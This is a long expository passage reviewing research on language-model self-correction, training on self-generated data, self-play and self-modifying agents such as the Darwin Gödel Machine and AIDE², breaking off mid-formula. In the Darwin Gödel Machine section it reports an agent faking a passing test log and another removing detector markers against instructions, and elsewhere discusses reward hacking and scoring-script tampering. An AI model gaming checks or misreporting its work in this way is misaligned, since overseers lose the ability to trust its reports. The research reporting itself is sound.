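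Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the tests behind Self-Refine, which asked for text containing a list of required words. The feedback prompt contained fuller instructions than the original prompt. When they put the full instructions in the original prompt, first drafts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

That result concerned models revising their reasoning without help. But *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey from 2024, found that self-correction works when models get reliable outside feedback or when developers train them for it on a large scale.

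### What newer models gain from a second look

By late 2025, models were much stronger, but many still had trouble finding their own mistakes. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. To pass, an answer had to meet every criterion on a checklist of about ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5 per cent at first and 31.3 per cent after five turns without help. It reached 75.8 per cent when given the criteria, and 94.7 per cent when told which ones it had missed. It could evidently make many of the necessary changes but did not recognise that they were needed. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this, because Lee and colleagues derived most checklists from reference answers, so a criterion can give away part of the solution.

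Some answers are easier to check than others. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that revised their work once without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Finding them can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution line by line. On this task, revision removed about 66 per cent of the errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent. Revision made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1 per cent of these problems, compared with up to 13.25 per cent on tests of general reasoning and expert knowledge.

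Chen and colleagues cite the study by Stav and colleagues as evidence that unaided correction is still of some use when a task has explicit constraints. The results are more favourable than that, since revision helped on every benchmark when averaged across the models, including word games with no single right move. There were exceptions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns in the game Codenames and scored worse. Stav and colleagues did not test whether several fresh answers would have helped as much as one revision.

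Literary translation has no such checker. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested up to four rounds of revision with nine models and seven language pairs. The most reliable method was to translate a long passage as a whole, then revise it sentence by sentence with a simple request to make it better. Professional translators rated the output of four of the models. Revision improved fluency, style and terminology for all four, but slightly reduced accuracy, or faithfulness to the original, for three of them.

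Tan and colleagues then had a strong and a weak model revise each other's work, and an automated judge scored the results out of 100. After three rounds, the strong model had raised the score of the weak model's translation from 64.8 to 88.3, while the weak model had lowered the strong one's from 85.7 to 75.5. The models were no more likely to change words they had been unsure of than words they had been confident about. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model mostly rewrites a draft towards what it would have written itself. A model revising its own work this way soon stops improving it. The strong model's score for its own translation was 4.0 points above where it started after two rounds, and 3.6 points above after four.

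Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, often revise within a single response. They propose an answer, write something like "wait", and check it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined this habit in eight such models on five sets of math problems and found that over 90 per cent of the checks only confirmed the previous answer. Everything after the first proposed answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. *FoE* ("Forest of Errors", 2026) reports that later solutions within a response correct fewer errors than the first one does. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) finds that the first reasoning step largely determines the outcome.

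These findings come from models that check their work in one continuous stretch of writing. Systems that criticize answers as a separate task have done much better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline in which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 repeatedly verified and refined their proofs. The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the same models solved without it. Aletheia, a research agent with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, autonomously settled four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. So Huang and colleagues' result no longer holds as a general claim about what models can do, though their explanation still fits many of the failures.

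### Why longer thinking raises scores

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each word it writes. Writing down the intermediate results of a long multiplication therefore lets it do far more calculation than giving the answer immediately, and it can use each result in the next step. Researchers call using extra computation at answer time *test-time scaling*, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* counts Self-Refine as an example.

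Repeated attempts also help. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, its attempts are independent, and a reliable checker recognises a correct solution. The chance of success rises to 75 per cent with two attempts, 87.5 per cent with three and about 94 per cent with four. The score nearly doubles, but the model still has a 50 per cent chance on any single attempt. Each extra attempt adds half as much as the one before, whereas in a compounding process the gains would grow.

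Without a checker, software can generate several answers to a problem and pick the most common one. In a test by Huang and colleagues, a version of GPT-3.5 solved 76.7 per cent of school math problems with one answer each, 82.5 per cent by picking from three answers and 88.2 per cent by picking from nine. Three copies of the model that criticised one another's work for two rounds also generated nine answers per problem, but solved only 83.0 per cent. Some gains that look like self-correction may therefore come from generating more answers.

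The extra computation can be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues in which revision and search at answer time could work better than using the same amount of computation on a larger model. They also cite an analysis of 34 set-ups in which the best gain, 7.1 points, took about 20 times as much computation. The score returns to its old level when the extra computation is switched off.

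### When notes outlast the session

Shinn and colleagues had already extended output revision with Reflexion, in which an agent carried lessons from one attempt to the next. But the agent usually kept only one to three lessons, and it used them to retry the same task. A lesson specific to that task, such as that the pan is not in the second cupboard, would not help it in a different kitchen.

Later agents keep more information from their earlier work. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), agents that operate a computer turned records of earlier runs into a plan, followed it, and then revised it for the next round. GPT-5 became more reliable with each round. Claude stayed slightly below its starting level, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a mathematics system called Ansatz that stores facts, plans and counterexamples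 and reuses its experience on other problems. A language model, not a formal proof checker, decides which intermediate claims to accept, so Ansatz could also carry mistakes into later work.

Improvements from revision begin to accumulate when the system keeps something that changes how it handles later tasks. One example is a note to "count the words before handing over a notice", provided that the software loads it in later sessions. Saving the librarian's finished notice in a folder isn't enough. The note leaves the weights unchanged, but memory is part of the scaffold, so the system has modified itself. Zhou and colleagues make much the same distinction, placing the revision of an attempted solution in the loop that carries out a task, and retained changes to memory or skills in the RSI loop.

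Accumulated notes may still not compound, just like the travel-booking agent's line about time zones, and they may not help at all. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite, instruction files written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while files written by models produced no measurable gain.

An experiment in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes closer to recursion, because models redrafted their own prompts over many rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 88 drafts in nine runs, adopted only 25, and in every run eventually decided that it had nothing more to improve. GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts and rarely stopped. But it held fewer than three test conversations per round, while Claude held 14 to 18, so the higher adoption rate doesn't show that GPT-4o improved more. A long series of adopted changes may only mean that the evaluator is lax.

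### Does revision count as self-improvement?

The best argument for using the term is based on the whole system, not just its weights. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) includes revision at answer time because the cycle of attempt, feedback and change resembles training, except that it produces a better answer instead of new weights. A correct third draft is more useful to a user than a faulty first one. Revision also uses the ability to recognise and fix faults, which more ambitious kinds of self-improvement need. Snell and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues quote, called the use of extra computation at answer time "a critical step towards building generally self-improving agents". Developers can also train a model on its revised answers, which makes some of the benefit permanent.

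The best argument against calling this recursive self-improvement (RSI) is that revising an answer doesn't change the model. If developers then train the model on its revised answers, the training changes it. That is a step towards a self-improving agent, but the model isn't one yet. Revision without memory also falls outside the definition of RSI that Zhou and colleagues use, because the system retains nothing.

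This objection shows that "recursive" is the wrong word for revising outputs. Even *weak* self-improvement, Yudkowsky's term for human culture, requires more than that, because culture preserves what people learn.

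## A model trained on data it produced

Training a model on data it produced stores improvements in its weights, so they last beyond the session. The model produces answers, tasks or scores, an evaluator selects which of them to train on, and training updates the weights. The updated model then produces the next batch. Chen and colleagues consider this the closest to an industrial standard among the methods they survey.

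### One round of the loop

Suppose developers have 1,000 math problems with an answer key and a model that solves about 30 per cent of them.

1. The model attempts all 1,000 problems and writes out its reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key. It keeps the 300 solutions that match and discards the other 700.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write solutions like those 300.
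4. The developers test the new model on problems it has not seen. Say it now solves 36 per cent.
5. The new model attempts the 1,000 problems again, gets perhaps 380 right, and the cycle continues from step 2.

The model wrote all of the training text, but the answer key came from outside. The key makes training favour the approaches that lead to right answers. Without it, the model would train on all 1,000 attempts and mostly learn to do what it already does, including its mistakes.

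The loop tends to produce smaller gains over time. Problems that the model never solves add nothing to the training set, and the model learns little more from those it always solves. To keep improving, it needs new problems that it can solve some of the time.

Versions of the loop differ mainly in who sets the problems and who checks the answers. People usually choose how to update the weights, although SEAL, a system that Zhou and colleagues describe, writes some of its own update instructions.

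### Learning from reasoning that worked

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) ran this loop on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The researchers had large sets of questions with answers but only a handful of worked examples, so the model had to write the reasoning itself. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. They then removed the hint from the training text, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. This let the model learn from some problems it could not yet solve.

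GPT-J got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right when given only worked examples. After 16 rounds of training on data it produced, it got 89.5 per cent of sums with up to five digits right. On common-sense questions it reached 72.5 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the process until the scores stopped rising. In each round they trained the original model on the newest solutions, because repeatedly training the same copy risked fitting it too closely to the examples. Improvements therefore carried over from one round to the next only through the training set.

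If the filter checks only the final answer, a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning passes, and the model learns that reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR also often harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### A model that grades itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers, because requests such as "explain this contract to my grandmother" have no answer key. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five. They then trained it to write answers more like the best of the four and less like the worst.

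With GPT-4 as the outside judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9 per cent before any self-training, 15.4 per cent after one round and 20.4 per cent after two. More interestingly, the model also became better at grading. Its rankings of two answers matched human rankings 78.7 per cent of the time at first, then 80.4 and 81.7 per cent. A better grader can select better training data for the next round, so in this case, unusually, self-training improved part of the process that produces the improvements.

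But the effect was small. Training on grading examples that Yuan and colleagues had filtered by human rankings had already raised the model's agreement with such rankings from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent, and two rounds of self-training added only 3 points. The model's answers also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. Its score on school math problems fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in practice and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading.

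Later results were less encouraging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a version of the method for four rounds as a baseline, and the model's agreement with human judges rose from 63.0 to 64.1 per cent, fell to 60.2 and ended at 61.5. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a model trained on its own judgements won 20.3 per cent of comparisons after one round, 21.8 after two and 16.9 after three. Reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the drop.

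### Problems the model invents

Researchers then had the model set the problems too. They call this *self-play*, after programs that learn a game by playing against themselves.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave one model two roles. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. As solver, it sees only part of this information and has to work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program. The interpreter also checks the solver's answer, so no person writes the problems or the answer key.

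The proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's success rate, except that it is zero if the solver always fails. A puzzle solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, one solved in seven out of eight earns 0.125, and one solved every time earns zero. This trains the proposer to pose problems that the solver can only just solve, and those problems get harder as the solver improves.

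The combined code and math score of a coding model with 7 billion weights rose from 40.2 to 50.4 after it was trained this way. Its math score rose 15.2 points, although it trained on no math problems, and it slightly outscored similar models trained on thousands of human-selected examples. Larger models gained more. On tasks like those in training, the models with 7 and 14 billion weights kept improving after 200 training steps, while a model with 3 billion levelled off.

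"Zero" refers only to this last phase of training. The models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and Python also came from outside the models.

R-Zero, another 2025 system, was designed to work without Python. It invents math questions in plain language, answers each one several times and treats the most common answer as correct. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds alongside R-Quest, their attempt to fix it. Both started from a small model that averaged 46.17 on seven math tests.

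| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score | 49.10, in round 3 | 51.92, in round 10 |
| Score in round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Valid questions in round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round 10 | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Most common answer correct in round 10, valid questions only | 2.06% | 54.69% |

R-Zero trained on questions that drew split answers, which were assumed to be moderately hard. But questions with a missing condition also draw split answers. By round five, only 39.5 per cent of its new questions made sense, and only 27.6 per cent of those the filter kept did. To test whether bad questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, 507 of which were invalid in one version and repaired in the other. The model scored 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones.

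R-Quest teaches the solver to reject faulty questions and penalises the question writer for repeating itself. It relied on a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the examples from which the solver learned to recognise faulty questions. R-Quest avoided collapse, but its gains did not compound. Its score had passed 49.10 by the end of the first of ten rounds, so more than half of its total improvement over the original model came in that round.

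Even when a computer checks every answer perfectly, a model can generate poor problems to train on. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. One copy of a 7-billion-weight model tried to prove 3,323 theorems, while a second copy wrote easier practice theorems related to the ones still unsolved. When the second copy's reward depended only on whether its theorems were the right difficulty, it learned to write long, contorted statements with many clauses joined by "or". These were suitably hard and gave the first copy more to train on, but they helped it less with the original theorems.

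Bailey and colleagues added a third copy, the guide, which marked down irrelevant or messy practice theorems. After about 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the theorems than a version with 671 billion weights managed in four attempts at each. To estimate where progress would end, they fitted a curve to the share *R* of theorems solved after *C* attempts:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)ᴮ).

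R₀ is the starting share, C₀ marks the middle of the climb and *B* sets its steepness. As *C* grows, C₀/C shrinks towards zero and *R* approaches the ceiling, *A*. The estimated ceiling was 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. These extrapolations are uncertain, but both are well below 100 per cent. The guide stayed fixed throughout, and Bailey and colleagues suspect that the hardest theorems need one that also learns.

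Most other runs are much shorter. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, found little or no further gain after the second round. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), scores levelled off after the third of six rounds. *RemoteZero* (2026), on interpreting satellite images, neared a plateau after six rounds on a fixed set of data, but further tests with a growing set suggest that the shortage of data was the main cause. *MM-Zero* (2026), which also works with images, was still improving in its fifth and last round. The amount of training in a "round" can vary widely, so these numbers are a poor guide to which method is best.

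A model can learn from data it produced because computation is limited, according to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A model can therefore write problems by working in the easy direction and practise solving them in the hard one. This adds no new facts about the world, but it can turn the model's existing knowledge into new skills. Liu and colleagues argue that the process stalls unless the problem writer and the checker keep up with the solver, the model gets more capacity, and the system brings in outside material. Several successors to Absolute Zero use outside material. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), SPICE draws its questions from documents and R-Few uses a few human-labelled examples.

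Giving a source document to a model that writes problems does not ensure that the problems are based on it. In *SCOPE* (2026), the model was supposed to base its tasks on a source text, but without quality checks it produced generic tasks unrelated to the text, because these also earned the reward.

### Model collapse

The best-known argument that such loops must fail is based on *model collapse*. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied models in which each generation is trained on text generated by the previous one. Rare material disappears first, and the output eventually degenerates.

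Chance alone can start this process. Suppose an unusual turn of phrase occurs in one sentence out of 100, and a model writes 100 sentences to train its successor. The probability that none of them contains the phrase is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the phrase is missing from the successor's training data, and the successor cannot pass it on. Larger samples delay the loss, but even rarer phrases can still disappear. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the end point, *total collapse*, as a model assigning all its probability to a single word or word fragment.

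Two conditions matter in this scenario: new model-written text replaces the original data, and nobody filters it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) changed the first condition by training each generation on the original human data plus everything the earlier models had written, and errors no longer grew without limit.

A model can avoid collapse without improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on such a growing mixture can still end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* is more pessimistic, describing collapse as highly sensitive to even small amounts of model-written data. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* found that the term "model collapse" is used for at least four phenomena.

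Nobody knows how much outside data is enough. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that models degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. The human share does shrink in the growing mixture. If each round adds as much model-written text as there was human text at the start, only one-eleventh of the total is human after ten rounds. The theoretical argument and the bounded-error result for the growing mixture presumably rest on different ideas of degeneration, since a bounded error can still be large.

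Filtering changes the second condition. In the example with 1,000 problems, the answer key adds information in every round even though the model writes all the text, so results about unfiltered text do not carry over directly. But a filter preserves only the qualities it checks. R-Zero filtered its data and penalised repetition, but its five most common question types still grew from 17 to 69 per cent of the training set in five rounds. The penalty compared wording, so the same exercise in different words was not penalised. Model-written data can also pass on traits unrelated to the task, and a filter for correct answers would not remove them.

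### How far to trust the check

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability and find that the strongest self-improvement comes from systems with the strongest checks.

| Check, from strongest to weakest | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof is correct | The theorem may be useless, or a wrong translation of the original problem |
| Running the code | The program works on the inputs tested | The tests may miss errors |
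| Learned judge | The answer resembles ones that people or models rated highly | The model may learn what pleases the judge |
| The model's own confidence or agreement with itself | The model is consistent | It may be consistently wrong |

An answer key belongs near the second row, since it is reliable about the result and blind to the reasoning.

The bottom rows are weak because the model and its judge make the same mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong answer in seven attempts out of ten, a majority vote marks that answer as correct, and training makes it more common. Chen and colleagues cite research which found that self-rewarding training over-rewards the mistakes the model is most confident about. When a model trains against a separate judge, its true quality first rises and then falls, while the judge's scores may keep going up.

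Chen and colleagues call their ranking a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law", and that caution is justified. The results above fit the ranking fairly well. The Lean system was still making progress after 200 rounds, while the self-graded models faltered by the third and R-Zero fell below its starting point. But these systems used different models, tasks and amounts of training. The comparison between R-Zero and R-Quest is better controlled, and there the stronger check on questions clearly helped. Still, a strong check isn't enough on its own. Chen and colleagues cite coding models whose success rate climbed and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though real tests determined the reward.

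The ranking also suggests that progress will be uneven across fields. Cao and Yang (2026) observe in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that AI has made discoveries fastest where checking is formal, automatic and takes little effort, as in mathematics and code. A drug candidate may need years of trials, which rules out thousands of quick rounds of testing. A new scientific concept is even harder to check, because the problems that would prove its worth may not exist yet.

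### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, is an impressive example of a program that trained on its own data, but it is hard to fit into any definition of recursive self-improvement. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games, starting with only random weights and the rules of each game.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would by itself. AlphaZero plays against itself using the search, and training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of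 the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

Self-play suits board games unusually well because the rules determine who wins and the opponent always matches the learner's strength. Language models have to invent their own problems, and R-Zero and the first Lean set-up went wrong at that step.

AlphaZero also meets some demanding criteria. It changes its own weights, keeps the changes and uses the updated network to produce the next improvement, with no person in between. Yet its progress slowed once it played at a superhuman level, and it never got better at designing game-playing programs. DeepMind's researchers had written the search procedure, the training method and the architecture, and none of these changed.

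Inside the training loop, skill at chess helps produce more skill at chess. Chalmers's argument relies on this kind of feedback, but chess skill leads to nothing else. Programming is different, because people build AI systems by writing programs. A loop that makes a model better at code strengthens a skill that could be used to improve the loop, and the math gains in *Absolute Zero* suggest that the benefits spread beyond the training tasks. However, *Absolute Zero* did not use the model's improved programming to improve the loop. The reward formula, the Python checks and the training method stayed the same throughout training.

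## A system that rewrites its own code, weights or design

A self-modifying system can change more than the training loops of AlphaZero and *Absolute Zero* do, because it may also edit the procedure that produces its improvements.

Yampolskiy separates self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement (RSI). Self-modifying software alters its own code, whether or not the change improves it. Some computer viruses do this only to escape detection. Self-improving software gets better at its task, typically by tuning itself against a fixed measure. Software capable of RSI can replace its whole method several times, and each new version is better at producing the next.

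Suppose a coding assistant edits its own instruction file. Merely rewording the file is self-modification, and it becomes self-improvement if the new file helps the assistant solve more tasks. The improvement is recursive only if the assistant has also become better at writing instructions for itself, which a higher task score doesn't show. The clearest evidence comes from having the old and new versions each try to improve the same system and comparing the results.

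### Three things a system might change

| | Scaffold | Weights | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can read | All of it, as ordinary text and code | The numbers, but not what they mean | The design, which is a fairly short program |
| What it can change | Instructions, tools, memory, order of work | Usually the training data and settings, rarely the numbers themselves | Anything in principle, but a new design normally needs new weights |
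| Who checks the change | Software, using test tasks that people chose | The same | The same, after a new training run |
| How long it lasts | Until someone, or a later edit, removes it | One session in test-time training, otherwise as long as people keep the model | As long as people keep the new model |

Chen and colleagues point out that weight updates made during use last only for a session, so a change to the weights is not always the more lasting one.

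### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how statements in arithmetic can refer to themselves.

1. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary tasks, a utility function and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its environment and its own code.
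2. While the ordinary program runs, a *proof searcher* derives one theorem after another from the axioms.
3. It is looking for a theorem of a particular kind: that switching to a specific piece of new code now would bring higher expected utility than keeping the old code and searching on.
4. When it finds one, the machine installs the new code, which may include a new proof searcher.

The comparison in step 3 includes the option of waiting for a better rewrite, so the machine does not adopt the first small improvement it finds.

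Some rewrites may be provable improvements, such as a new sorting routine that always gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps. It is harder to prove that a coding agent would benefit from a new tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another, depending on how developers trained its model. Nobody can write axioms that describe billions of learned weights well enough to predict this. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. Gödel's own work also implies that some useful rewrites may have no proof at all, so the machine would never make them.

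According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until there were powerful language-model agents. But the agents that followed were built without the proof.

### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each rewrite instead of proving that it is useful. Zhang and colleagues began with one simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. It had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round had five steps:

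1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it passes this stage it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

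The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to come next. This helps because the best route can lead downhill for a while. The ancestors of the best agent included two that scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues always chose the top scorer as parent, the final result was about 10 percentage points lower.

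After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, up from 20.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. A human engineer might have made the same changes. The agent learned to edit a few lines without overwriting the whole file, to try again if its first attempt had changed only tests, and to choose among several solutions.

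Some of these changes also helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues put two other models into the agent that had evolved on Polyglot, it gained only a little over one point with each. They count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, though the second is weak evidence.

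Sakana AI, which took part in the research, describes in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* how the system gamed its checks. In one case, an agent that had never run its tests wrote a fake log showing that they had run and passed, and it later took the log as proof that its code worked. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such false reports and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers in the text. Many versions addressed the problem, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it not to. They caught this because the archive records every change to the code.

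### An agent that improves research agents

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the scaffold of an agent that improves code for machine learning and similar tasks. The agent sees a public score while it works. After it submits a solution, software grades the solution on data the agent has not seen, and that private grade determines whether the rewrite stays. Hiding this grade from the agent makes cheating harder. All versions get the same budget for each task, so a version can't win by using more.

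In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

The first agent in the series always worked on its best solution so far and included its entire work history in every prompt. The last one switched between five strategies and used short summaries, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. It matched or beat Weco's agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the tasks that guided the rewrites didn't cover.

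The last agent was also less prone to *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 per cent, although no one had selected for this. The agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed, but an agent that can repair its scoring script can presumably also tamper with it. One rewrite added a rule for choosing the final solution, but the rule never changed which solution was chosen.

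Srikanth and colleagues call the process RSI because each accepted rewrite became the version that the next round edited. The rewritten agents did not do the editing themselves. In the main run, Weco's human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it edited used Gemini 3 Flash. The main run is self-improvement at most in Yampolskiy's terms, because the agent that made the improvements stayed fixed.

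*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agents that change while they are running. Live-SWE-Agent develops its own tools as it works on a software problem. Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program in memory while the program runs. This is almost literally the rewriting of "source code in RAM" that Yudkowsky described in 2008, but Gödel Agent rewrites only the scaffold, and the model inside it stays the same.

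### Did the editor improve?

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, because self-editing is a coding task. The assumption wouldn't hold for an agent that writes poetry, because writing better poems wouldn't make it better at editing its code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the part that solves tasks and the part that edits the agent into one program, and lets the editing part rewrite both.

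They also measured the editor separately by freezing it, giving it 50 rounds to improve an agent in a field new to the editor, and recording how much the agent's score rose. The DGM and AIDE² projects also ran comparisons.

| Comparison | Original or human-built editor | Evolved editor |
|---|---|---|
| DGM: SWE-bench tasks solved after 80 rounds | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| Hyperagents: gain in accuracy at grading olympiad math after 50 rounds | 0.00 | 0.62 |
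| AIDE²: average private grade after 50 rounds | 0.782 | 0.780 |

The DGM result suggests that the agents became better at editing code, because progress soon tapered off when the first agent made all the edits. But the full system also cost more than twice as much to run, and o1 suggested the improvements throughout. The researchers report repeated runs only for Polyglot, where three runs gave similar results.

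The full system also produced a larger share of new agents that could still edit code, at 51.3 per cent compared with 32.5 per cent with the fixed editor. However, the share was also 32.5 per cent in a version that let the editor evolve but kept no archive, so it depends on more than the editor's skill.

Hyperagents offers the strongest evidence. Its editors evolved on two unrelated tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training robots. They added records of past scores and a memory of what had worked, which were also useful in mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues transferred only the part that solves tasks, the gain was just 0.10, so most of the benefit came from the editor.

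The original editor was deliberately simple, though, and the first task agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Part of the 0.62 therefore comes from learning to use the right format.

A better editor may still bring only a one-off gain. In a longer experiment, the editors could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds. Systems that began with an evolved editor reached a median accuracy of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that began from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved editor gave a head start, but there was no clear sign that its lead grew. Higher scores are harder to raise, which may hide some of the effect. Zhang and colleagues say their work does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

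The best-known claims of recursion at this level rest on a few expensive runs. In what they call an "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues gave an evolved agent and Weco's agent the same system to improve, with three runs each. The evolved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps and Weco's in about 40, but both finished at nearly the same level. The runs varied too much for a firm conclusion, and more of them would have cost too much.

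The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, chooses which agents to develop further based on how well their descendants perform, because an agent that scores well does not always produce descendants that also score well.

### Changing the weights

None of these agents changed their models' weights. Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL), a system from 2025, lets a model influence its own weights by writing its training material. For example, after reading a report about a new railway line, the model might list facts that follow from the report and choose training settings. An ordinary training program then updates the weights, and a test checks whether the model can answer questions about the line without seeing the report.

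Zhou and colleagues explain that the test result also serves as a reward, which trains the model to write more effective material next time. The reward is meant to improve one part of the improver, its skill at choosing what to learn from. But a fixed training program still calculates every change to the weights, and SEAL discards the weights from each trial, keeping only the skill at writing training material.

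*Test-time training* also updates weights while a model is in use. Before answering a difficult puzzle, a model might practise on variations of it. The training program stores what the model learns in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that the software can remove afterwards. If it does, the change lasts for only one puzzle, much as output revision changes only one answer, and the next user gets the original weights. Even if the software kept the adapter, the model would still practise in the same way unless something changed that method too.

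Other projects use AI to search for the best way to retrain a model. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *ReSI* to make models safer. They specify that they use "recursive" in a bounded sense, because the search procedure and the tests stay fixed and only the target model changes.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) goes further by removing the training program. In its system, SELFWRITE, the model Qwen3.8-27B edits its own weights. In each generation, the model answers 500 math problems four times each and studies its answers. It can also examine its *activations*, the intermediate values the network computes as it works. It then writes a program that changes some of its weights.

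One such program compares the average output of a layer on wrong answers, *a*₁, with the average on right answers, *a*₂. The difference gives a direction *d*, which the program scales to length 1:

d = (a₁ − a₂) / ‖a₁ − a₂‖.

It then replaces the layer's weights *W* with

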